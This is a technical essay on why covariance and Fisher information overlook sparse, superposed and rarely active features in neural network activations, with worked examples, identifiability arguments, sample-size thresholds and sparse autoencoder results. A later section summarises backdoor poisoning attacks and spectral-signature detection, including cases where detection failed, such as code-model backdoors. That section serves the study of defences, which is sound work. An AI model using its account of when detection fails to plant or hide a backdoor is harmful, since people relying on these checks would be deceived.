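# What covariance and Fisher information miss about sparse, superposed and rarely active features

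## Second moments, sparse features and the dispute about them

A neural network uses a fixed set of trained numbers, its parameters, to turn each input into vectors of numbers, its activations. A large language model has billions of parameters and computes thousands of activation values at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers usually summarise these values rather than read them directly. Two common summaries are the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entries are average products of pairs of coordinates, and the Fisher information matrix of the parameters, whose entries are average products of derivatives. Both are second-moment statistics, which are averages of squares or pairwise products over many inputs.

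Critics argue that second-moment summaries lose much of what a network represents, especially properties that appear on few inputs and share dimensions with other properties. Defenders reply that second moments capture most of what matters for a network's typical behaviour.

### Mean, covariance and whitening

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and four inputs produce the activation vectors (4, 3), (0, −1), (3, 0) and (1, 2). Their mean is (2, 1). The uncentred second moment is the average product of two coordinates without subtracting their means. It is 6.5 for h₁ with itself, 3.5 for h₂ with itself and 3.5 for h₁ with h₂. Covariance is the same average after subtracting the means. Subtraction turns the four vectors into (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each coordinate has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5.

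If we arrange these numbers in a matrix C, the variance along any unit vector u is uᵀCu. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses C to find the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. In the example, the first direction is the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 4, and the second is (1, −1), with a variance of 1. An analyst who could keep only one number per input would keep the position along the first diagonal, which accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance.

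Whitening is a change of coordinates that makes the covariance matrix the identity. Here we take the two principal directions as axes and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, 2 and 1, which moves the four points to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Rotating them by 45 degrees then moves them to (±1, ±1). Each input has one nonzero coordinate before the rotation and two after it, but the covariance matrix is the identity in both cases, so we can't use covariance to choose between the two sets of axes.

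### Fisher information

Fisher information concerns the sensitivity of a network's outputs to its parameters. Write q(y | s) for the probability that the network assigns to output y on input s. The derivative of log q(y | s) with respect to a parameter θᵢ is the rate at which a small change in that parameter raises or lowers the log-probability of y. The entry of the Fisher matrix for a pair of parameters is the average product of their derivatives:

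Fᵢⱼ = E[ (∂ log q(y | s) / ∂θᵢ) · (∂ log q(y | s) / ∂θⱼ) ]

The Fisher information averages over inputs from the data and, for each input, over outputs drawn from the network's own distribution (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). Many implementations use only the correct output for each input, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, derives this version by replacing the network's distribution with one that puts all its probability on the correct output.

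A small case shows how Fisher information is linked to covariance. If a model reads the two activations above and answers "yes" with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ₁h₁ − θ₂h₂)), the entries of its Fisher matrix are Fᵢⱼ = E[q(1 − q)hᵢhⱼ]. When both parameters are zero, q is always one half, so the Fisher matrix is exactly a quarter of the uncentred second-moment matrix. The Fisher matrix then has 1.625 and 0.875 on the diagonal and 0.875 off it.

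The diagonal Fisher keeps one number per parameter, the average squared derivative, and drops every interaction between parameters. In the example, the full matrix shows that raising both parameters by the same small amount shifts the output distribution between five and six times as much as raising one and lowering the other, but the diagonal alone gives the two changes equal effect. Researchers accept the loss of these interactions because the full matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters, which is 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters.

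### Why researchers use these summaries

Both statistics give more weight to the directions or parameters that a model uses more on the data, which makes them natural guides to what to keep. A direction has a large variance if activations move along it often or far, and a parameter has a large Fisher value if small changes to it alter the output on many inputs, or by a great deal on some. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) list five uses of the diagonal Fisher: removing parameters, choosing which parameters to train, measuring how similar two tasks are, protecting old skills while a network learns new ones, and merging models.

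The covariance and the diagonal Fisher also take little compute. The covariance can be computed with running sums in a single pass over the data, and for a layer of 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, however many tokens are processed. Computing the diagonal Fisher takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Li and colleagues found that even this computation may be unnecessary, because Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared gradients. In six experimental settings, that average performed about as well as the diagonal Fisher.

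Methods built to find individual features can require a lot of storage and computation. One such method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Liu and Han (2026) note in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, required roughly 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

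Theorists make the same simplification. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) models activations as a sum of features and, for tractability, keeps only each feature's variance, ignoring the covariances between features.

### Features, sparsity and superposition

The case against second moments depends on a particular picture of what activations contain. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a token refers to a certain famous person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions and write the activation vector as a weighted sum:

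h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Each wᵢ is a fixed direction in an m-dimensional space, and xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. The activation probability p is the share of inputs on which xᵢ is not zero. A feature is sparse if its p is small, and rarely active if its p is very small. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for language, since most tokens do not refer to any given person.

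In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so a readout along one of them also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and rebuild them through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. A model without the ReLU behaved like PCA and kept only as many of the most important features as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

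When features are sparse, a nonlinear decoder can recover two of them from one dimension with few errors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension through h = x₁ − x₂, and each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both are active, which happens for a fraction p² of inputs. At p = 0.01 it explains about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature, whereas the best linear readout explains half at every value of p.

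Real networks presumably work on a much larger scale. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The model above is also an idealisation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most work on superposition assumes sparse, uncorrelated features, and argue that correlations between features change how a network arranges them.

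Interpreting a network in these terms requires recovering the directions wᵢ from observed values of h. The directions are identifiable from a given statistic if it determines them uniquely up to order, sign and scale. These ambiguities are unavoidable. For example, doubling wᵢ and halving xᵢ leaves h unchanged. PCA is poorly suited to recovering the directions. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) notes that PCA returns no more directions than there are neurons and forces them to be orthogonal.

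### Statistics above the second order

Cumulants are a convenient way to describe what lies beyond the covariance. There is one for each order, and the cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants. The second is the variance. The fourth, in the notation of Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, is

κ₄(X) = E[(X − E[X])⁴] − 3 Var(X)²

A Gaussian variable's cumulants above the second are all zero. A matched Gaussian, which has the same mean and covariance as the real activations, therefore preserves all their second-moment information but nothing else.

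Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Suppose a feature equals +a or −a with equal chance when active and is otherwise zero. Forré's calculation, restated in terms of the activation probability p, gives an excess kurtosis of 1/p − 3 for any strength a. This is 7 at p = 0.1, 97 at p = 0.01 and 997 at p = 0.001. A feature whose strength is Gaussian when it is active also has positive excess kurtosis, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). However, a non-Gaussian variable can have zero excess kurtosis, as the three-valued feature above does at p = 1/3.

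Fourth moments can reveal differences between rotations of whitened data that covariance misses. In the earlier example, the rotation changes each coordinate's excess kurtosis from −1 to −2 but leaves the covariance unchanged. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to recover independent sources. It whitens the data and then looks for the rotation whose axes are as non-Gaussian as possible.

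### Two charges and a defence

People who say that second moments "miss" sparse features may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

**Non-identifiability** is the objection that different sets of feature directions can produce exactly the same second moments. The rotation of the whitened points is a simple example. If two candidate sets have the same mean and covariance, estimating these more precisely with more data cannot distinguish the sets. A different statistic would help, or an assumption that rules out one of the candidates. But a different statistic also fails when the features are independent Gaussians of equal variance, because a rotation then leaves their entire distribution unchanged, as Forré shows.

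The **low weight** objection is that a rarely active direction is present in the statistic but contributes almost nothing to it, roughly in proportion to p. An analyst who keeps only the largest principal components, or the parameters with the largest Fisher values, will usually discard that direction. A small sample may not contain the feature at all. Collecting more data or reweighting towards the rare inputs can help.

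Neither criticism implies the other. Features active on half of all inputs can dominate the covariance even when it cannot be used to tell them apart. A feature active on one token in a million can have its own dimension, so that PCA would in principle recover its direction, but still rank last by variance.

Defenders of second moments can grant both points and still object that the critics are asking for the wrong thing. Training minimises an average loss, and an average gives little weight to rare inputs as well. If the aim is to predict or preserve what a network does on typical inputs, then a statistic that weights directions and parameters by their use has roughly the weighting one wants, whether or not it can name a single feature. For one kind of question this is exact. Shi and colleagues give the average squared error of a linear readout for features with mean zero and no added noise:

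error = tr( (M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ )

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, M holds the overlaps between readout directions and feature directions, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula has no term for sparsity or kurtosis, so very sparse features and Gaussian ones with the same covariance give the same error.

Practical results also support the diagonal Fisher. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones, penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its Fisher value on the old data. Van de Ven tested it on a set of small photographs split into five tasks that the network learned in sequence. Average final accuracy was 69.5 per cent without the penalty, 84.9 per cent with an exactly computed diagonal, and 83.4 per cent with the crudest approximation in the comparison.

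## Why covariance cannot pick out superposed directions

The non-identifiability objection rests on a short piece of algebra. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W with m rows, and the vector x holds the feature strengths, the weighted sum from the previous section becomes h = Wx. Suppose that the features are independent and that feature i has variance vᵢ. Subtracting the mean from h leaves a sum of terms (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])wᵢ, and the covariance is the average of this sum times its own transpose. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features. The terms for two different features average to zero because the features are independent, which leaves only the n terms that pair a feature with itself:

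Cov(h) = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + vₙwₙwₙᵀ = W D Wᵀ

D is the diagonal matrix of the variances. (Uncorrelated features would give the same result. Correlated ones would add further unknowns.)

### The rotation argument

Write A = W D^(1/2), so that column i of A is the direction wᵢ times the standard deviation of its feature. The covariance is then AAᵀ. Now take any orthogonal matrix Q with n rows and columns, which means that QQᵀ = I, and replace A by AQ:

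(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = A QQᵀ Aᵀ = AAᵀ

The columns of AQ are n new scaled directions, each a mixture of the old ones, and they give the same covariance. Conversely, any set of n scaled directions with this covariance equals AQ for some Q. The covariance therefore narrows the candidates to this family but cannot single out one member of it.

Q acts on the n-dimensional feature space, not on the activations. Rotating the activations would usually change the covariance, but Q changes only the feature directions we use to explain it. Knowing the mean of h doesn't help identify the directions either, because the feature means are also unknown and we can adjust them to fit whichever directions we choose.

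Statisticians have long known this from factor analysis, which psychologists developed in the 1930s to explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) states the usual textbook result that a matrix of factor loadings and any orthogonal rotation of it generate the same covariance. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the formal objection to Anderson and Rubin, who proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. They also quote the statistician Shalizi, who asks how we can interpret the factors if we can rotate them freely.

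*Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) proves its theoretical results for the covariance and the number of factors, and leaves the choice of rotation, which covariance cannot determine, to a later step. In a superposed layer, covariance cannot determine even the number of factors. Factor analysts infer this number from the rank of the covariance after removing noise, and that rank cannot exceed m, however many features the layer represents.

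### Counting the unknowns

Counting unknowns shows roughly how much information the covariance matrix lacks. In m dimensions, each feature has m unknowns, m − 1 for its unit direction and one for its variance, so n features have nm. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so it gives only m(m + 1)/2 equations. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and eight features per dimension has about 134 million unknowns and 8.4 million equations, or 16 unknowns per equation.

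The shortfall exists even without superposition, though superposition makes it larger. With exactly as many features as dimensions, the covariance is still m(m − 1)/2 numbers short, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in m dimensions.

Covariance can fail to determine the feature directions even when it has more distinct entries than there are unknowns. Two features in 100 dimensions are described by 200 numbers, and the covariance has 5,050 distinct entries. But the matrix has rank two, so these entries depend heavily on one another, and one angle remains undetermined. An analyst can find the plane that contains the two features but not their directions within it.

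### Two examples with a round covariance

Suppose each feature is nonzero with probability p = 0.01, and when nonzero is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each feature then has mean zero and variance 0.01.

If two such features lie along the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, the covariance is 0.01·I. Every direction has the same variance, and rotating the pair leaves the matrix unchanged, as with the whitened points earlier.

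Suppose five features in the plane point at the corners of a regular pentagon. Their horizontal components are the cosines of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The squares of these are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which sum to 2.5. The squared vertical components also sum to 2.5, and the products of horizontal and vertical components sum to zero. The covariance is therefore 0.01 × 2.5·I = 0.025·I.

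Both matrices are also the covariance of a round Gaussian cloud, so PCA has no preferred axis for either. In a finite sample, the variances will differ slightly by chance and software will still return two axes, but a fresh sample would give an unrelated pair.

The covariance doesn't reveal the number of features either. Two orthogonal features that are each active on 2.5 per cent of inputs also give 0.025·I, and so do a hundred features spaced evenly over a half-turn and each active on 0.05 per cent. In all these cases, the average number of active features per input is 0.05, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries.

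A scatter plot of the pentagon data would clearly show the feature directions. About 95.1 per cent of inputs sit exactly at the origin, and 4.8 per cent sit at one of ten evenly spaced points at distance 1. The matched Gaussian is a round cloud with only about two points in a billion at distance 1 or more. Covariance loses the directions because it only records averages of squares and products of the coordinates.

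Something similar happens with real text. Rohe and Zeng computed the leading principal components of 300,000 New York Times articles, using data on which of 102,660 words each article contained. When the components are plotted against one another, the points form streaks radiating from the origin. PCA found a useful subspace, but its axes did not line up with the streaks. Varimax, a rotation method from the 1950s that uses fourth powers of the coordinates, rotated the axes to align with them.

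### Which arrangements hide everything

The pentagon belongs to a general class. The covariance is a multiple of the identity whenever the outer products wᵢwᵢᵀ, weighted by the variances, sum to a multiple of the identity. For unit directions with equal variances, the condition is

WWᵀ = (n/m)·I

Mathematicians call such a set of directions a unit-norm tight frame. Any three or more directions spaced evenly around a circle form one, and so do the four directions from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

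Tight frames are also the arrangements with the least interference. Shi and colleagues give the lower bound. For n unit directions in m < n dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions sum to at least n(n − m)/m, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. Only tight frames reach this minimum, because the eigenvalues of WWᵀ always sum to n and their squares sum to n plus the total squared overlap. The sum of squares is smallest when all m eigenvalues are equal, which makes WWᵀ a multiple of the identity. If a network's features have equal variance, then the lower the total squared overlap between their directions, the less the network's covariance reveals about those directions.

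It is unclear how far this applies to trained networks. The bound limits which arrangements are possible but doesn't predict which one training will reach. In toy models, features often form small groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces, such as a triangle in one plane and a pentagon in another. If every feature has variance v, the triangle's plane has variance 1.5v in every direction and the pentagon's has 2.5v. PCA could then separate the two planes, but it could not find any feature direction within them. Elhage and colleagues are much less certain that these geometric patterns occur in real networks than that superposition does. Correlations between features can also change the arrangement.

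Elhage and colleagues also explain why finding one direction by other means would not help find the rest. Without superposition, an analyst could find an interpretable direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next, much as PCA does, but with superposition, removing a direction damages the features that overlap with it. In the pentagon, removing the first feature's direction collapses the other four onto a single line.

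### When the covariance is not round

The rotation argument also holds when variance differs between directions. PCA then has definite axes, but they need not be the feature directions.

If two features, each with p = 0.01 as before, point 30 degrees above and 30 degrees below the horizontal, their covariance has 0.015 and 0.005 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. PCA returns the horizontal and vertical axes, which are the sum and difference of the feature directions, and neither is a feature. The two variances differ by a factor of three, so more data will only make the analyst more confident in these axes. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction with "cat" and "car", which seem to be features in a sense in which "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", the mixtures PCA would return, are not.

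The covariance matrix contains no sign of the mistake, because two orthogonal features along the horizontal and vertical axes, active on 1.5 and 0.5 per cent of inputs, would produce exactly the same matrix.

### Why most projections look Gaussian

If the activations are Gaussian, their mean and covariance describe them completely, so an analyst could look for lost information by checking whether they are Gaussian. Superposition makes the obvious check, plotting the activations along a few directions, unreliable.

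The value of h along a direction u is the sum of the terms xᵢ(u·wᵢ). Each term is zero on most inputs and far from Gaussian, but by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms tends towards a Gaussian if no small group of terms dominates. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that superposing many sparse variables has this effect.

The Diaconis–Freedman effect is a more general result of this kind about high-dimensional data. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) describes it informally. When many data vectors have nearly equal length and are nearly orthogonal, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian, whatever the structure of the data. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses a related result to explain how distributions very far from Gaussian can look almost Gaussian when projected onto a few dimensions.

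Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that conditions of this sort are necessary as well as sufficient. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from a distribution in q dimensions. As q grows, most projections onto a fixed number of dimensions approach a standard Gaussian if and only if the squared length of X divided by q approaches 1 and the inner product of X and X′ divided by q approaches 0. A superposed layer is also a projection, since W maps n feature strengths to m coordinates. But a trained W is not random and m is not small, so the theorem suggests what to expect in networks without proving it.

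Two of their examples show when projections do not look Gaussian. In one, the coordinates are independent but have unequal variances, and most projections approach a Gaussian only if the largest single variance becomes a negligible share of the total. A feature strong enough to dominate the variance would therefore remain visible in the projections.

In the other example, which concerns sparsity, each of q coordinates is usually zero and rarely takes a fixed large value, with an average of λ coordinates active at once. If λ stays fixed as q grows, most projections approach a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian. The variance of each draw is proportional to the number of active coordinates, which follows a Poisson distribution, and a draw with no active coordinates is exactly zero. The excess kurtosis of this mixture is 3/λ. At λ = 0.05, the pentagon's level of activity, it is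 60, and about 95 per cent of draws are zero. At λ = 100 it is 0.03, which is hard to tell from a Gaussian. Even very sparse features will therefore look Gaussian in projection if there are enough of them that many are active together.

Suppose that 32,768 features have unit directions that form a tight frame in 4,096 dimensions, and that on average 100 features are active on each input, each with value +1 or −1. The variance is then 100/4,096 in every direction, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16. Values along a typical random direction would look close to Gaussian, but along a feature's own direction, the feature shifts the value by 1, more than six standard deviations, on the 0.3 per cent of inputs where it is active. PCA cannot single out this direction because the variance is equal in all directions, and a random search is very unlikely to find it.

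Dümbgen and Zerial therefore warn against inferring that data are Gaussian because several projections look normal. For the same reason, *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) recommends looking for projections that are far from Gaussian, because these are particular to the data set. This rule is sensible but can miss interesting projections. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* points out that a projection sometimes looks Gaussian for a reason other than the general effect, and suggests that one "too close" to Gaussian to result from that effect may be interesting.

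### When covariance does identify directions

Covariance can identify feature directions if an outside assumption rules out the other rotations. The simplest such assumption is that the features are orthogonal and have distinct variances. Multiplying the covariance by a feature direction wᵢ then gives a multiple of wᵢ, with a different multiplier for each feature, so PCA returns the feature directions. If two features have equal variances, covariance cannot distinguish their directions from any other orthogonal pair in the same plane.

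This assumption cannot hold in a superposed layer, by definition. An analyst cannot use the covariance to test it, because every covariance matrix has a full set of orthogonal principal directions. An orthogonal explanation therefore always fits perfectly, as it did for the two features 60 degrees apart.

A less obvious assumption is that some observed coordinates each depend on only one underlying factor. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) calls these coordinates anchors. In text data, an anchor would be a word that applies to a single topic. The paper's method, the sparse VAE, learns a small set of factors and a neural network that generates the data from them, with each coordinate depending on only a few factors.

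A small linear case shows why anchors help. Suppose that two independent factors x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, generate five coordinates:

h₁ = h₂ = x₁, h₃ = h₄ = x₂, h₅ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂

The covariance between h₁ and h₂ is 1, as is the covariance between h₃ and h₄. Every other pair has a covariance of 0.5 or less. The largest off-diagonal entries therefore identify the pairs of anchors, and each pair gives one factor. The covariance alone cannot determine the factors, because rotating them leaves it unchanged. The assumption that anchors exist rules out most rotations, because they would make h₁ depend on both factors, and it would then no longer be an anchor.

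Moran and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models. They assume that every factor has at least two anchors that depend on it in the same way. They also assume that two anchors of the same factor covary more strongly than an anchor and a non-anchor, and that each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the covariance matrix uniquely determines the set of anchors as the data grow. The last assumption would fail if, say, every article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, because the anchor words of the two topics would be equally correlated.

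This theorem is a counterexample to the claim that covariance never identifies factors. Its factors are Gaussian and may be correlated, so neither sparse activity nor any higher-order statistic contributes to the result. The sparsity is in the map from factors to coordinates. In practice, searching the covariance for anchors would take laborious tuning to decide which entries are close enough to count, so the sparse VAE instead uses a prior that favours sparse maps.

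A superposed layer cannot satisfy the anchor assumption because it has too few coordinates. Two anchors for each of n features require at least 2n coordinates, but a superposed layer has fewer than n, which is too few even for one anchor per feature.

There is also little reason to expect anchors in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues class it among representations whose coordinate axes have no special status, because one could apply an invertible linear change of coordinates to the vector and undo it in the weights that read from it without changing the model's output. An anchor in one coordinate system would generally not be an anchor in another.

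Anchors are more plausible in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, because this encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 such neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were often active, each neuron responded to a single feature. At an activation probability of 0.01, some neurons still responded to one feature and others were mixed, responding to several. At 0.001, every neuron was highly mixed. A covariance method might therefore find a few features that have their own neurons in such a layer. These will tend to be the more important features, because the less important ones were the first to be represented by mixed neurons.

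## How little a rarely active direction moves the covariance

To study the low weight objection on its own, take the easiest case for PCA: one feature whose direction is at right angles to everything else the layer represents. The feature has strength a with probability p and is otherwise zero. Its mean is pa and its mean square is pa², so the variance it adds along its direction is

pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

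When p is small, a feature that is active with probability p and strength a adds a variance of very nearly pa². A feature a hundred times rarer than another must therefore be ten times as strong to add the same variance.

### A rise of one per cent

Suppose the rest of the layer's activity along this direction is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the feature adds a = 10 on one token in 10,000. The variance rises only from 1 to 1.01, even though a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations less than once in 10²³ draws.

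Excess kurtosis changes much more than variance does. The background's fourth cumulant is zero and the feature's is about pa⁴, which is 1 here, so the excess kurtosis along the direction rises from 0 to 0.98. This is about a², or 100, times the feature's effect on the variance. The factor depends on the feature's strength, since both effects are proportional to p when p is small. A feature with a strength of 1 instead of 10 would add about 0.0001 to each statistic. Kurtosis is therefore more sensitive than variance to rare features only if they are strong when active, and it takes a lot of data to estimate (a later section gives the amount).

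### How many tokens PCA needs

If the background variance is 1 in all directions, the feature's direction has the largest variance in the layer, and with unlimited data PCA would return it first. With a finite sample, PCA returns whichever direction varies most in that sample. If no feature is present and every true variance is 1, the largest sample eigenvalue in d dimensions with N tokens still tends towards (1 + √(d/N))². For d = 4,096 and a million tokens, the sample eigenvalues then spread from about 0.88 to 1.13.

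Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out how large a true eigenvalue must be to escape this spread. If all the others equal 1, an eigenvalue of 1 + δ produces a separate sample eigenvalue only when

δ > √(d/N)

Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the same limit as it would without the feature. At a million tokens the threshold is a rise of 6.4 per cent, so PCA cannot pick out a feature that adds 1 per cent. The threshold falls to 1 per cent at N = d/δ², or about 41 million tokens. Even at 100 million tokens, the feature's eigenvalue would be only slightly larger than the others, settling near 1.0141 while they reach up to 1.0128.

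The table applies the same formulas to features of strength 10 in 4,096 dimensions.

| Activation probability | Rise in variance | Excess kurtosis | Tokens PCA needs | Active tokens among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 23.5 | 4,200 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.2 | 410,000 | 410 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.98 | 41 million | 4,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 4.1 billion | 41,000 |

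The last column shows that PCA needs a hundred times as many tokens to find a feature that is ten times rarer. The number of active examples it needs is therefore not fixed but grows tenfold, because the inactive tokens add noise too.

Most of these tokens are needed to find the direction. If an analyst already knew it, a million tokens would be enough to detect a 1 per cent rise in variance, because a variance estimated from a million Gaussian values has a standard error of about 0.14 per cent.

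Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Network activations are real-valued and not exactly Gaussian, so the token counts are estimates. The result also assumes that all other variances are equal, which is a more serious problem. In a trained layer they differ widely, and PCA can then miss a rare feature even with unlimited data. Suppose the background has a variance of 2 along one axis and 1 along another, and the feature adds 0.01 along the diagonal between them. The first principal direction turns only 0.3 degrees towards the feature, which is 45 degrees away. If the background variances were equal, it would point straight at the feature.

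Rare activations can still contribute heavily to the covariance if they are large. At a = 1,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, the feature would add 100 times the background variance. Some coordinates in language models do have rare values large enough to dominate the covariance.

### A rare group that PCA did find

In 2018, covariance had a notable success with a rare group of inputs. In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, someone adds a few training images that carry a small mark and a false label, and the trained network then assigns that label to any image with the mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the poisoned images in the covariance of the network's activations. If a fraction ε of the images with some label is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the mean activations of the clean and poisoned images, the covariance for that label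 is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term has the same form as the variance of a rare feature, with ε in place of p and the length of Δ in place of a. Tran and colleagues proved that PCA can separate the two groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance within either group in any direction. In other words, some threshold along the first principal direction then leaves less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. This is a far stronger signal than the 1 per cent rise above, because the poisoned images add nearly six times σ² when ε is small. At ε = 5 per cent, the gap between the means must be about 11 standard deviations, and at 1 in 10,000 it would have to be about 245. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant.

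They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added poisoned images equal to 5 or 10 per cent of one class. For each class, they projected the centred activations onto the first principal direction and removed the images with the largest squared projections, then retrained the network. In one case, the poisoned images were marked cars labelled "cat". They raised the largest singular value of the centred activations from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. One round of removal eliminated every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main settings. In the worst setting, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network gave the false label to only 2.0 per cent of marked test images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data.

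Two things made this group easier to find than a typical rare feature. First, a backdoor mark predicts the label by itself, so amplifying it helps the network fit the training data. The same method failed on the raw images, where training had not amplified the mark. Second, the analysis ran on each class separately. The 250 images were about half a per cent of the whole training set but 5 per cent of their class, which made ε roughly ten times larger. An analyst who can guess which inputs contain a rare feature could do the same with a language model by analysing those inputs separately.

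The method works less well when the groups are closer together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that the method found no poisoned images in most of the cases tested, apparently because the poisoned and clean images hardly separated. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the method for models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time even at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the 2018 condition requires a gap of more than 24 standard deviations. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method, but only as a first step, to flag suspicious examples for later processing.

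### Sparse dictionaries use nearly the same weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help with non-identifiability, because they look for sparse features and can have far more directions than the layer has dimensions. They help less with the low weight of rarely active features, because they usually learn by minimising average squared reconstruction error.

A latent is an entry in an SAE's code together with its direction in the dictionary. If an SAE has no latent for a feature but reconstructs everything else perfectly, its average squared error is pa², the feature's uncentred second moment, or p(1 − p)a², its variance, if a constant offset absorbs the mean. In the earlier example, leaving out the feature would add 0.01 to the average squared error, compared with a total variance of about 4,096. The share of variance explained, a common measure of an SAE's quality, would fall by about two parts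 in a million.

Shi and colleagues avoid this weighting by dividing the error on each feature by that feature's own variance. An omitted feature then scores zero, the same as a constant guess, however rare it is. But computing this score requires the true features, which researchers rarely know outside synthetic data.

Even with a sparsity penalty, a latent for a rare feature can lower an SAE's average loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with a penalty of λ times the total strength of the active latents. For an isolated feature with strength a greater than λ/2, the best latent value is a − λ/2, and the latent lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)². This saving is positive for any p above zero, so an SAE with unlimited latents and unlimited training would benefit from a latent for even the rarest feature of this strength. When latents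 are limited, rare features are the first to go without one because they give the smallest savings.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues measured something close to this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model, and searched for latents specific to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, while rare ones usually did not. For all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so that frequency was somewhat below one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that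 a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with on the order of a billion live latents.

The model knew some of the concepts that seemed to be missing from the SAEs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. Some of that information may still be present in combinations of latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, the correlation with frequency could come from the SAEs' training or from the model itself representing rare concepts less distinctly.

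Even the number of latents counted as live depends on how often they activate. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65 per cent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead by this definition. A working latent for a concept that appears on one token in 10 million would have about a 37 per cent chance of being classed as dead, so some of the "dead" latents may have been rarely active.

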